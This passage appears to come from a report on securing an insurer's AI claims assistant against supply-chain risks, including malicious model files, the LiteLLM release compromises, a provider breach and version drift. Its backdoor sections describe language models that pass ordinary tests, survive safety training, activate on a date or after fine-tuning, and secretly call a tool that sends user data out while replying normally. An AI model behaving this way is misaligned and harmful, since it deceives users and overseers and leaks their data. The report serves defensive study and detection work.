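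An unfamiliar account may still be legitimate, however. Large developers typically publish full-precision weights, and volunteers make many of the quantized files that people run. The insurer may therefore have to choose between using an unknown volunteer's file and quantizing the original itself. Quantizing it takes more work but leaves one fewer party to trust. Hugging Face's verified badges help identify an organisation, though Siddiq and colleagues point out that they are not security audits. A publisher's digital signature, where one exists, is better evidence than a name.

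Sometimes a file's size is enough to expose a fake model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a 10.2-kilobyte file presented as a language model. A model with 500 million weights would need about 500 megabytes at one byte per weight, which is some 50,000 times the size of the fake. People downloaded the fake 108 times in three days, while every scanner on the hub either reported "No issue" or had not yet finished.

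### What a count of flagged models means

Security companies often publish much larger numbers than Malspark's five. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, which scans Hugging Face's library, had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, an average of nearly seven per affected model. Because the total is a count of issues, it can't be used to determine how many of the models were malicious.

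Siddiq and colleagues show what such totals can include. They ran the tool Bandit on the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, and it flagged 7.7% of them. But 78% of its findings were assert statements, which check a programmer's assumptions and are usually harmless. YARA, a tool that searches for the signatures of known malware and other patterns, flagged 7.0%. About 83% of its matches were with the signature of a 3D graphics file format. The researchers concluded that most of these matches were not clear evidence of malware.

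A large count of flagged models becomes useful once the reader knows which rule produced it and how many of those models an analyst confirmed as malicious. A model without a flag is not necessarily safe, because scanners mostly search for known patterns. A flag also may not prevent downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a file that remained publicly available even though the hub had marked it unsafe.

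### Why a backdoor passes ordinary tests

Ordinary tests contain few or no triggers, so a backdoored language model can pass them as easily as the traffic-sign detector did. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors lowered the models' scores on a standard conversation test by less than 1%, yet the triggers worked more than 94% of the time. Triggers of two or three words accidentally activated the backdoor on at most 0.3% of ordinary queries.

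A tester cannot try every possible phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a trillion three-word sequences, which would take about 32 years to try at a thousand a second. The trigger may also be something other than a phrase. In *SilentCall* (2026) it was a system date in 2026, so no test with the date set to 2025 would have activated the backdoor. When the backdoor did activate, the agent gave the user its usual reply but also made a hidden call to a tool that sent data to an outsider. Someone who read only the replies would have missed this, so the insurer should log every action the assistant takes during testing.

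### After fine-tuning, merging or distillation

Neither fine-tuning on clean claims letters nor safety training reliably removes a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from their test models. Training against deliberately difficult inputs even made those backdoors harder to detect, as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that specialised removal methods have done better in tests. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) still counts complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

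*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work from the same year in which fine-tuning itself activated a backdoor. A base model with such a backdoor would behave well in the insurer's tests and change only after the contractor fine-tuned it. The insurer should therefore test the model before and after fine-tuning.

Merging combines the weights of several models, often by averaging them. Averaging a backdoored model with the clean model it came from halves the change that planted the backdoor, which may or may not be enough to stop it working. The user also has to trust the publisher of every model in the merge.

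Distillation trains a new model to imitate an older one's answers. A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to carry over, because if none of the training prompts contains the trigger, the new model gets no direct examples of the hidden behaviour. A trigger made of ordinary text could easily appear in the prompts, and the new model could then learn the backdoor. Distillation also takes too much compute to be a practical way of routinely cleaning downloaded models.

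### What detectors achieve

Reese and colleagues summarise TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Its teams mainly used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, but it needed much more computing power. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved challenge for both approaches.

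Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, reduces the computation needed to search for a trigger by exploiting models' tendency to memorize the examples that planted a backdoor. The scanner first gives the model only the opening markers of a conversation and collects 510 outputs, some of which may repeat those examples. It then extracts recurring strings and measures how each one affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Finally, the scanner tests whether the ten best candidates change the model's replies. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor.

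The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply (88%) and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise none in about one of every 18 such tests.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal to a hub that scans every model. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner detects 88% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag 88 backdoored models and 999 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models will have backdoors.

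The insurer instead wants to know how far a clean result should reassure it. If it began with a 1% chance that its model had a backdoor, a clean result from a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors would lower the chance to about 0.12%. That assumes any backdoor would be of the type the scanner was built to find. If only half of the likely backdoors are of that type and the scanner misses all the others, the chance falls only to about 0.56%.

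Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that the insurer reaches only over the internet, and it works best on backdoors with fixed outputs. It also depends on the model having memorized the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model of their own.

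Their alternative is to train a presumably clean reference model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The prompts on which the two models still differ most may be close to the trigger. This method requires no guess about the backdoor, and it ranked relevant prompts well above chance for several kinds of hidden behaviour. But someone must still study the ranked prompts to judge whether the model has a backdoor. The researchers had added a few prompts related to the known triggers to the test set, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

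Other results depend heavily on the conditions of the test:

- Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors from the weights alone. Both base models were small, and the method did worse when the attacker trained the model to evade it.
- The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated all five clean models "suspicious" and none "clean". It called none of them "backdoored", so its false-alarm rate was either 0% or 100%, depending on what the user does about a "suspicious" rating.
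- When a trigger was a concept and not a fixed phrase, *ToxScreen* could recover only the general category. Qin, Hua and colleagues also looked for triggers based on meaning, and already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A system can also monitor a model for backdoors while the model is in use, without having to find the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites detectors with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that, given one input that activates the backdoor and one that doesn't, they score the first higher more than 99% of the time. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores above 94% for every method it tested on a simple, well-learned trigger, but some methods had more difficulty with a complex one. Nearly all this research used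 backdoors that researchers had planted for testing. Yan, Mo and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that high accuracy on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real-world backdoors.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may never find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test can detect. The attacker they consider is a company that a customer hires to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

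In one construction, the attacker adds a part to the model that checks each input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Only the attacker has the signing key. A customer who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which it differs from an honest model. The proof assumes, as everyday digital signatures do, that forgery would take an unrealistic amount of computing. A customer with access to the weights might notice the extra part.

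In the other construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Nobody with realistic computing power can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof covers random Fourier features, a much simpler learning method than those behind language models, and assumes that a certain mathematical problem about lattices is hard.

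If the assumptions hold, no practical scanner can certify every model from an untrusted trainer as free of backdoors. This does not imply that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors, or that detectors are useless against cruder ones.

### An order of checks before adoption

The insurer can save effort by starting with quick checks that don't require loading the model. The effort estimates below are rough and assume one model and an experienced engineer.

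| Check | What it can catch | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Follow the link from the publisher's own website; compare the account name, file size and any published hash | Imitations and reused account names | Under an hour |
| 2. Choose a format that holds only weights; refuse custom code or read it | Code that runs on loading | Minutes, or a day or more to read the code |
| 3. Scan every file, and compare the chat template with the original | Known malware, hidden data and altered templates | One or two hours |
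| 4. Load the model on an isolated machine with no passwords or internet access | Code that the scanners missed | Half a day to set up |
| 5. Test the model in its intended job, before and after fine-tuning, and log every action | Poor performance and some backdoors | Several days |
| 6. Run a backdoor detector on the weights | Mainly fixed triggers with fixed replies | Hours or days of computing, and a specialist |
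| 7. Store the approved copy and install only that | Later changes at the source | Storage and some administration |

If a model fails one of the first three checks, the insurer can reject it before spending days on tests. Any new version has to start again from the first check, because a publisher can change the template without changing the weights.

Check 6 is the hardest to justify. The insurer's ranking uses an assumed 1% chance per year of a poisoned model and a loss of $4 million, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. A scan that lowers the chance to 0.56% would save about $17,500 a year. That could justify some specialist time for an assistant that recommends payments, but probably not for a model that only sorts incoming mail.

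## Libraries, release pipelines and serving software

Even if the model passes every check, the insurer's gateway still handles every letter and draft, and holds the insurer's key for the provider's hosted model. A larger company might keep keys for a dozen providers in one gateway. According to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise*, anyone who compromises LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, can reach the user's accounts with every connected provider.

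Orchestration tools, which run AI agents and connect them to other programs, hold similar collections of keys. Conor Sherman of the security company Sysdig told Assured Intelligence (2026) that AI pipelines now connect model accounts, cloud services and release credentials, so a single break-in can spread widely. Keys can also leak without an attacker. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that an error in its handling of custom filters could copy users' keys, in readable form, into logs that administrators could open.

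Attackers target release pipelines because one pipeline can reach many users. LiteLLM's pipeline publishes a package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, and container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. An AI company may publish its models through the same pipeline as its software. Attackers compromised LiteLLM's releases twice in 2026, and the controls that would have stopped the first attack would mostly have failed against the second.

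### March: a compromised security scanner

Trivy is an open-source tool that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP published a malicious version of it. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag names a particular version, but anyone who controls the project can point it at different code, so users who requested an old version by its tag could receive the new malware.

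LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to check its own code. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, name three weaknesses that together exposed its publishing credentials:

- The pipeline did not fix Trivy at a known version.
- All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read things that only the publishing step needed.
- That environment held long-lived credentials for PyPI and the container registries.

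On 24 March the attackers used stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM 1.82.7 and, soon afterwards, 1.82.8. Initial evidence in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), written during the company's investigation, suggested that the attackers bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and database credentials, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even when the user was not using LiteLLM.

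A mistake by the attackers helped to expose them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again and so started another copy. When one developer's computer ran out of memory, he traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. The figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes in a secondary summary of PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and about three hours in other accounts. In its notice, LiteLLM tells users to check for installations between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. This is the safest window to search because PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, although a company's own package cache could have supplied a copy later. The notice's GitHub search script stops at 12:44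 by default.

Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because the image pinned its dependencies to exact versions instead of accepting the newest. People who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version were at risk, as were people who used an agent framework that installed it as a transitive dependency.

Three days later the campaign reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Datadog Security Labs advised treating every credential on an affected machine as stolen, because deleting the package does not revoke keys the attackers already have. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

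### October: malware from the official pipeline

After March, LiteLLM built a new pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, but the October attack began outside it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that the company accidentally published on 27 May. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and identified the exposed keys that they needed to revoke, but nobody revoked the master key.

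The platform used a GitHub access token, which works like a password. It needed permission only to propose changes, but LiteLLM had used a token from the account that owned its entire GitHub organisation. This kind of token also bypasses the second proof of identity that GitHub asks for before some sensitive changes.

On 10 October an attacker entered the platform with the master key and took the owner's token. The attacker then ran programs in LiteLLM's repositories that stole other credentials, including the access tokens of two engineers, and deleted the records of those runs within minutes. After these runs, LiteLLM had 11 days to catch the intruder before any user installed malware. Zanki (2026) reported the runs on 23 October in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*.

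On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real repository, BerriAI/litellm, which has no hyphen. The attacker could not get approval for this change, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

As a further safeguard, a special account normally has to approve each LiteLLM release that an engineer starts, and that account works only from a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and a second engineer's to approve it. In its follow-up post, *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM acknowledges that "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version, 1.107.0.

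The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026) gives the times, all in UTC:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:08–11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and changes the source repository |
| 11:39–11:40 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The container images appear |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
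| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the images |

The package was available for about an hour and 45 minutes, and the images for just over two and a half hours. LiteLLM's staff learned of the attack shortly before 13:00, nearly an hour after the outside report. It was before six in the morning in California, and they had to wake the people who could remove the images. An automatic alert about the changed restrictions could have warned them before publication, but only if someone had been on duty to read it.

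The security company Wiz estimates that users downloaded the package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of publication, the attacker was testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense, which Wiz calls "LLMjacking".

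Nobody has a list of the affected organisations, so any total would be an estimate. Download counts don't show how many were affected, because a company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times, while a single download can supply many servers. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

### Which controls would have worked

The table compares the main controls, assuming that LiteLLM or its users had applied them properly.

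| Control | March | October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pin the scanner to a copy known to be good | Keeps the malicious Trivy out | No effect |
| Separate scanning from publishing | Keeps the scanner away from the publishing credentials | Little effect, because the attacker controlled the publishing step |
| Replace long-lived credentials with ones that soon expire | Makes stolen credentials useless unless the attackers act at once | Makes the key leaked in May useless by October |
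| Give each token only the permissions it needs | Little effect, because a publishing credential has to be able to publish | Stops the platform's token from changing the release pipeline |
| Require approval from the office device | Probably no effect, because the attackers appear to have bypassed the pipeline | Blocks the engineers' tokens, but the owner's token can remove the rule |
| Users wait a day before installing a release | Avoids both malicious versions | Avoids the malicious version |

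Short-lived credentials for both internal tools and publishing are the only supplier-side control that would probably have interrupted both attacks. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to replace the stored PyPI password with trusted publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved pipeline a temporary credential for each release. This helps against an attacker who steals the password and uses it elsewhere. In October, however, the attacker controlled the approved pipeline, which could have obtained a new credential legitimately.

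The same reasoning applies to the signing system that LiteLLM introduced in November. Signing no longer relies on a stored key that could be stolen, but a compromised official pipeline could still sign malware.

Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have relaxed the approval rule with the owner's token, so keeping the rule strict might not have prevented the attack. They think the attacker used the two engineers' tokens to make the logs look less suspicious. Anyone who controls an account that can change an approval rule can bypass the rule. A supplier should therefore keep that account out of everyday tools and require a second person to approve any change to the release rules.

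A deployer can't impose these controls on an open-source project, but it can look for signs of them. The insurer could check whether the gateway's maintainers publish their release process and whether they explained their last incident in detail. LiteLLM's unusually frank posts make the company look careless in places, but a supplier that publishes nothing may be no safer.

### The package that LiteLLM did not use

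On 11 May 2026, between the two LiteLLM attacks, researchers at Aikido Security discovered the "Mini Shai-Hulud" campaign. The attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the AI company Mistral's package for using its models in Python programs.

The malware in the mistralai package ran only when a program imported the package. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models but was unaffected, because its developers had written their own code to send requests to Mistral and so never installed mistralai.

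The insurer could likewise ask whether it needs each package in the gateway. Each one it removes leaves one fewer group of maintainers to trust, and dependencies account for much of the code in an AI system. But the insurer's replacement code may contain its own mistakes, and fewer outsiders will look for them. The insurer could reasonably write a few simple requests by hand, but it would be unwise to write its own encryption library.

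### Servers open to the internet

Serving software includes the inference server, which loads a model and computes its replies, and any gateway in front of it. If the inference server does not require a login, an attacker who reaches it can at least use the model at the operator's expense, without tampering with a release. If the software also has a flaw that lets outsiders run code, the attacker may get the model's files and everything else on the machine.

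*Off Guard* (Shriki, September 2026) reports a Wiz scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. About 290 of them (9.6%) accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan did not cover gateways on private networks, so the rate for all LiteLLM users may be very different.

Wiz also found two new flaws. One let an attacker use an invalid credential to open a session with the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools, and Wiz confirmed it on hundreds of public servers. The other, in the feature that lets operators write their own safety filters, let a logged-in user run code with full control of the host. An attacker could therefore start with a default key and reach the operator's cloud account.

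Some of LiteLLM's other flaws in 2026 affected only particular setups. One critical flaw affected only operators who had turned on an optional login method, and another required three specific conditions. The insurer can't determine from the version number alone whether such a flaw applies, so engineers should also record the gateway's important settings in the inventory.

The insurer's gateway only needs to accept requests from the claims assistant and send them to the local model and the provider, so engineers can block all other connections. Blocking incoming connections keeps most outsiders from reaching a flaw in the gateway. Blocking outgoing ones would have stopped the March malware from sending what it stole to the lookalike address. A spending limit on the provider's key would also cap the bill if someone stole the key. A malicious gateway could still alter a suggested payment, because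 it can change what passes between the assistant and the model without opening a new connection.

### What a pin fixes

A pin can specify a version or the hash of an exact file. A version on PyPI may include several files, for example for different kinds of computer, and publishers used to be able to add more files years later. An attacker with a stolen credential could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version. PyPI knew of no case of this happening, but in July 2026 it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old (Willison, 2026). Pinning to a hash already prevented the problem, because a new file would not match.

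The same weakness is more obvious in container images. In October the attacker moved labels including "latest" and "main-stable" to their own images. An operator who had chosen "main-stable" for safety would have received malware at the next update. Pinning an image by its hash would have kept the old copy in place.

Pins also have to cover transitive packages. If the insurer pins the gateway but lets the installer choose the newest versions of all its dependencies, the installer can still install a malicious release of one of them. Tools can record the exact version and hash of every package in a lock file, and engineers can then install from that file.

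Pinning software to a fixed version can keep out new malware, but it also preserves any flaws in that version. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on "a known safe version" such as 1.82.6 until it announced a later verified release. It had checked that version against its source code and found no malware. LiteLLM later disclosed a serious SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. A user who followed the March advice and never updated the pin would have avoided the malware but remained exposed to this flaw.

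### Waiting and patching

Waiting before installing a new release protects users because other people often discover malicious releases quickly. All three malicious LiteLLM versions were removed within a day. But waiting also delays security fixes. *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) relayed advice on 15 October to patch LiteLLM immediately. Six days later, users who installed the newest version as soon as it appeared got the malware.

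AI has sharpened this conflict. Wiz used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to search LiteLLM's code for weaknesses. Attackers can use AI in the same way on a published fix, because comparing the old and new code shows where the flaw was. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer say in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* (2026) that anyone can now ask a model to do this as soon as a release appears. They used to expect attacks after security announcements, but now assume they will follow releases.

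This example uses invented numbers to show how the insurer might choose a delay. It keeps the earlier assumption of a 4% chance per year of a malicious dependency, and assumes that waiting a day avoids 80% of malicious dependencies and waiting a week avoids 90%. Six releases a year fix a serious flaw, and attackers can exploit each flaw from the day its fix appears. For each day the gateway goes without the fix, the chance of a successful attack is 0.02% if the gateway is isolated and 0.5% if it is open to the internet.

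| Delay | Chance per year of a malicious release | Added chance from late fixes, isolated gateway | Added chance from late fixes, open gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| One day | 0.8% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Seven days | 0.4% | 0.8% | 19% |

With these figures, a one-day delay cuts the total for an isolated gateway from 4% to about 0.9%, and a one-week delay cuts it to about 1.2%. For an open gateway, a one-day delay barely lowers the total and a one-week delay makes it much higher. These results depend on people finding malicious releases quickly. If attackers learned to keep their malware undetected for a month, a one-day delay would achieve little.

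Widespread delays in installing new packages could also leave everyone waiting for someone else to find the problem. A user whose computer was crashing raised the alarm in March, and a security researcher did so in October, 26 minutes after publication. Security companies can examine new packages without installing them on working systems, so delays would not stop this kind of detection, but they might prevent chance discoveries like the one in March.

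The insurer could wait several days before installing ordinary releases and use a faster route for security fixes. An engineer would confirm the fix through a separate channel, because an attacker can describe malware as an urgent fix. The engineer would then review the changes and test the fix on an isolated server before installing it the same day. Testing also catches honest mistakes. In July 2026, two LiteLLM versions accidentally stopped some users' systems from reusing earlier computations. Every request still succeeded, so teams could detect the problem only from their bills. Those that reported it were spending two to three times as much per day.

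### Private patches and proofs

LiteLLM addresses the patching problem by giving some customers the fix before publishing it. On 6 October it completed a fix for a critical flaw that affected only systems with an enterprise license. The flaw let an outsider who could reach such a gateway become its administrator without logging in and, on some systems, then run any code. The company set up a private registry to give enterprise customers the fix, then published the fix and an explanation on 27 October.

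Jensen and colleagues call the pilot a success because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the details. But for three weeks engineers had to build, test and publish every release twice, and they spent most of that time adapting fixes for older versions. Telling customers and getting them to upgrade was harder than building the registry, and made the secrecy last a week longer than planned. The relaxed approval rule that the October attacker exploited was meant to help LiteLLM publish such fixes more often.

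Secrecy can also fail. From 10 October, four days after the private release, the attacker had owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories and may have been able to read the fix. Any customer with both the private and public versions could also find the fix by comparing them. The flaw did not affect users of the free version, so the pilot did not test the hardest case. If a future flaw affects everyone, those users will be exposed while paying customers upgrade, unless LiteLLM lets them into the registry too. In October, LiteLLM was considering how to do so. It has since opened a permanent registry and plans to use it for the first release of the most serious fixes from a review by the security firm Trail of Bits.

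A customer who froze all LiteLLM updates after the malicious release of 21 October, without having installed the private patch for a critical flaw, would still have had that flaw when its details became public on 27 October. A freeze on updates therefore needs an end date and an exception for verified fixes.

A longer-term remedy is software with fewer flaws to patch. In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Such work once took people years, and proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

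Each proof covers only the properties and conditions it states. For one library, the proof rules out crashes from memory errors only in certain test programs and for inputs up to a set size. It also applies only to the code Claude analysed. In October LiteLLM's pipeline took its code from a different repository, so no proof about the official source would have protected anyone who installed version 1.107.0.

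## Hosted models, agent tools and other outside services

When the insurer's local model is down, the gateway sends claimants' letters to a hosted model on the provider's computers. The insurer never holds that model, so it can't hash the weights, scan the files, keep an approved copy or go back to last month's version after a bad update. It has to judge the service from tests of its replies, the contract and whatever the provider reports.

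The insurer still controls what data it sends, which keys it gives the provider and what actions a reply can trigger. Most of its practical defences lie in these three controls.

### A breach at the provider

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Criminals broke into its systems twice in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The second time, they got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, so customers lost data through their supplier's supplier.

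One of those customers was Notion, which makes workspace software with a built-in AI assistant. The November dates below come from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). The October dates come from Greig and from 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese-language account of Fireworks' bulletin.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the first intrusion |
| 9 October | Fireworks announces that someone accessed internal keys, and reports no sign of leaked account or model data |
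| 23–24 October | Attackers get in again through the cloud company |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small dataset, which Notion finds to be synthetic test data |
| 3–4 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks, then deletes its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers may have accessed customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data the attackers reached |
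| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

The data came from fewer than 1% of workspaces and included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI. For most of those workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. Notion still told customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

Notion told its customers 34 days after Fireworks found the first intrusion and 16 days after the second, but only three days after learning that customer data might be involved. Notion's decision to disconnect on 3 November, when the evidence pointed only to test data, looks wise in hindsight because Fireworks' first account was incomplete. Deleting the data on 4 November could not remove copies that the attackers already had.

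*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes two other customers that had given Fireworks access to their own systems. Uber says an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's license data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Some records contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension for Claude Code in Cursor's marketplace cache.

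In Cursor's case, a breach at a company that runs models led to a tampered programming tool. An analyst who had listed Fireworks only as a place where data might leak would have missed that path. The insurer's ranking has the same weakness because it uses a $1 million loss for a breach at the provider. That figure may be reasonable if the provider sees only masked letters, but it is far too low if the provider also has a key to the claims database.

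### What the provider keeps

杨 reports that Fireworks by default keeps no data from its inference service, which runs models on customers' live requests, and that Fireworks found no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. This can be true even though attackers reached Notion's chat transcripts, because Notion also used Fireworks to classify past chats for a feature called Insights, and the leaked transcripts came from Insights. Fireworks may have stored them as a dataset, which its policy on live requests would not cover. This fits with Fireworks temporarily closing self-service uploads and downloads of datasets after the breach.

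A deployer should therefore ask about retention separately for every feature it uses, including logs, batch jobs and copies made for human reviewers. It should also ask whether the provider trains models on its data. A provider could delete the insurer's letters after 30 days but have already trained a model on them, and outsiders might then extract passages from that model.

Providers also serve many customers from the same machines, so a mistake can show one customer's data to another. In March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and part of their payment information. *OpenAIが利用していた分析業者Mixpanelへの侵入でAPI利用者の氏名やメールアドレスが流出した*, an entry in 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's Japanese-language register of corporate incidents, mentions that bug but mainly covers a breach at Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI used. The breach exposed names, email addresses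 and approximate locations of OpenAI's API users. OpenAI announced it on 26 November 2025 and stopped using Mixpanel. According to OpenAI, no conversations or API keys leaked. A provider's suppliers can leak customers' data even if they have no access to its models, so a map of the supply chain should include them too.

The insurer can't inspect how the provider keeps its customers' data separate, but it can have the gateway flag any reply that contains a name or policy number missing from the request. In most of these replies, the model will have invented the detail, which a claims handler needs to catch anyway, but a few might contain somebody else's data.

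### Outage and withdrawal

By the morning after the first warning, Notion had cut all communication with Fireworks. It also disabled Insights and stopped serving open-weight models through Fireworks. Customers that disconnect from a breached supplier can cause an outage in their own service, so a deployer with no alternative may hesitate to do it. David recommends practising the disconnection in advance.

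Withdrawal lasts longer. When a provider retires a model, the insurer also loses work, because its engineers have tuned the prompts, filters and test thresholds to that model. The insurer also can't rerun the model, so if a claimant disputes a letter from last year, the only evidence of how the system produced it will be what the insurer saved at the time: the full prompt, the retrieved passages, the settings and the reply.

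### The versioning gap

Cesarano and Monperrus use "versioning" to mean an operator's ability to pin every part of a system to versions known to work together, and to return to any earlier combination. Package managers largely provide this for ordinary software, because each package declares what it needs. AI systems also have parts that depend on each other in ways that nobody declares and no installer checks.

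A new version of a model can change the format of a reply that a program relies on. Suppose the insurer's prompt asks for a last line such as "Payment: 1250", and a program reads the number after the final colon. A new version might write "Payment: 1250 (deductible: 250)" instead. The program would then read 250, a plausible amount, without crashing.

An adapter also depends on its base model. It is a small file of learned adjustments that the serving software loads on top of a larger model, which avoids storing a whole fine-tuned copy. An adapter works only with the exact base model used to train it, and its effect on a newer version is unpredictable. A search index depends on its embedding model in the same way, as the earlier retrieval example showed.

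Cesarano and Monperrus want an equivalent of the lock file for all these parts, including which adapter goes with which base and which format each prompt requires. That would work well for the parts the insurer holds. For a hosted model, a lock file could record the version the insurer wants, but the provider could still stop serving it. To enforce the lock, the insurer would need a local copy or a neutral registry whose history nobody can rewrite, and a customer of a closed model normally has neither.

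### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known example of a changing hosted model dates from 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

The researchers' first test used only prime numbers, and critics objected that a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". The older GPT-4 had mostly answered "prime" and the newer one mostly "not prime", so the test might have measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of ability. The researchers then added an equal number of composite numbers, which produced the scores of 84% and 51%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test, so the newer version's 51% was hardly better.

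The distinction between a model's behavior and its ability matters less to the insurer than it did to the critics, because claimants suffer in both cases if the model starts answering "reject" where it used to answer "approve".

In 2023, developers could already request dated versions of GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, although people using the ChatGPT website could not. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far when they add that users had no earlier version to return to. A dated name is worth having because an undated one can behave like the "latest" label on a container image, which somebody else can point at new contents.

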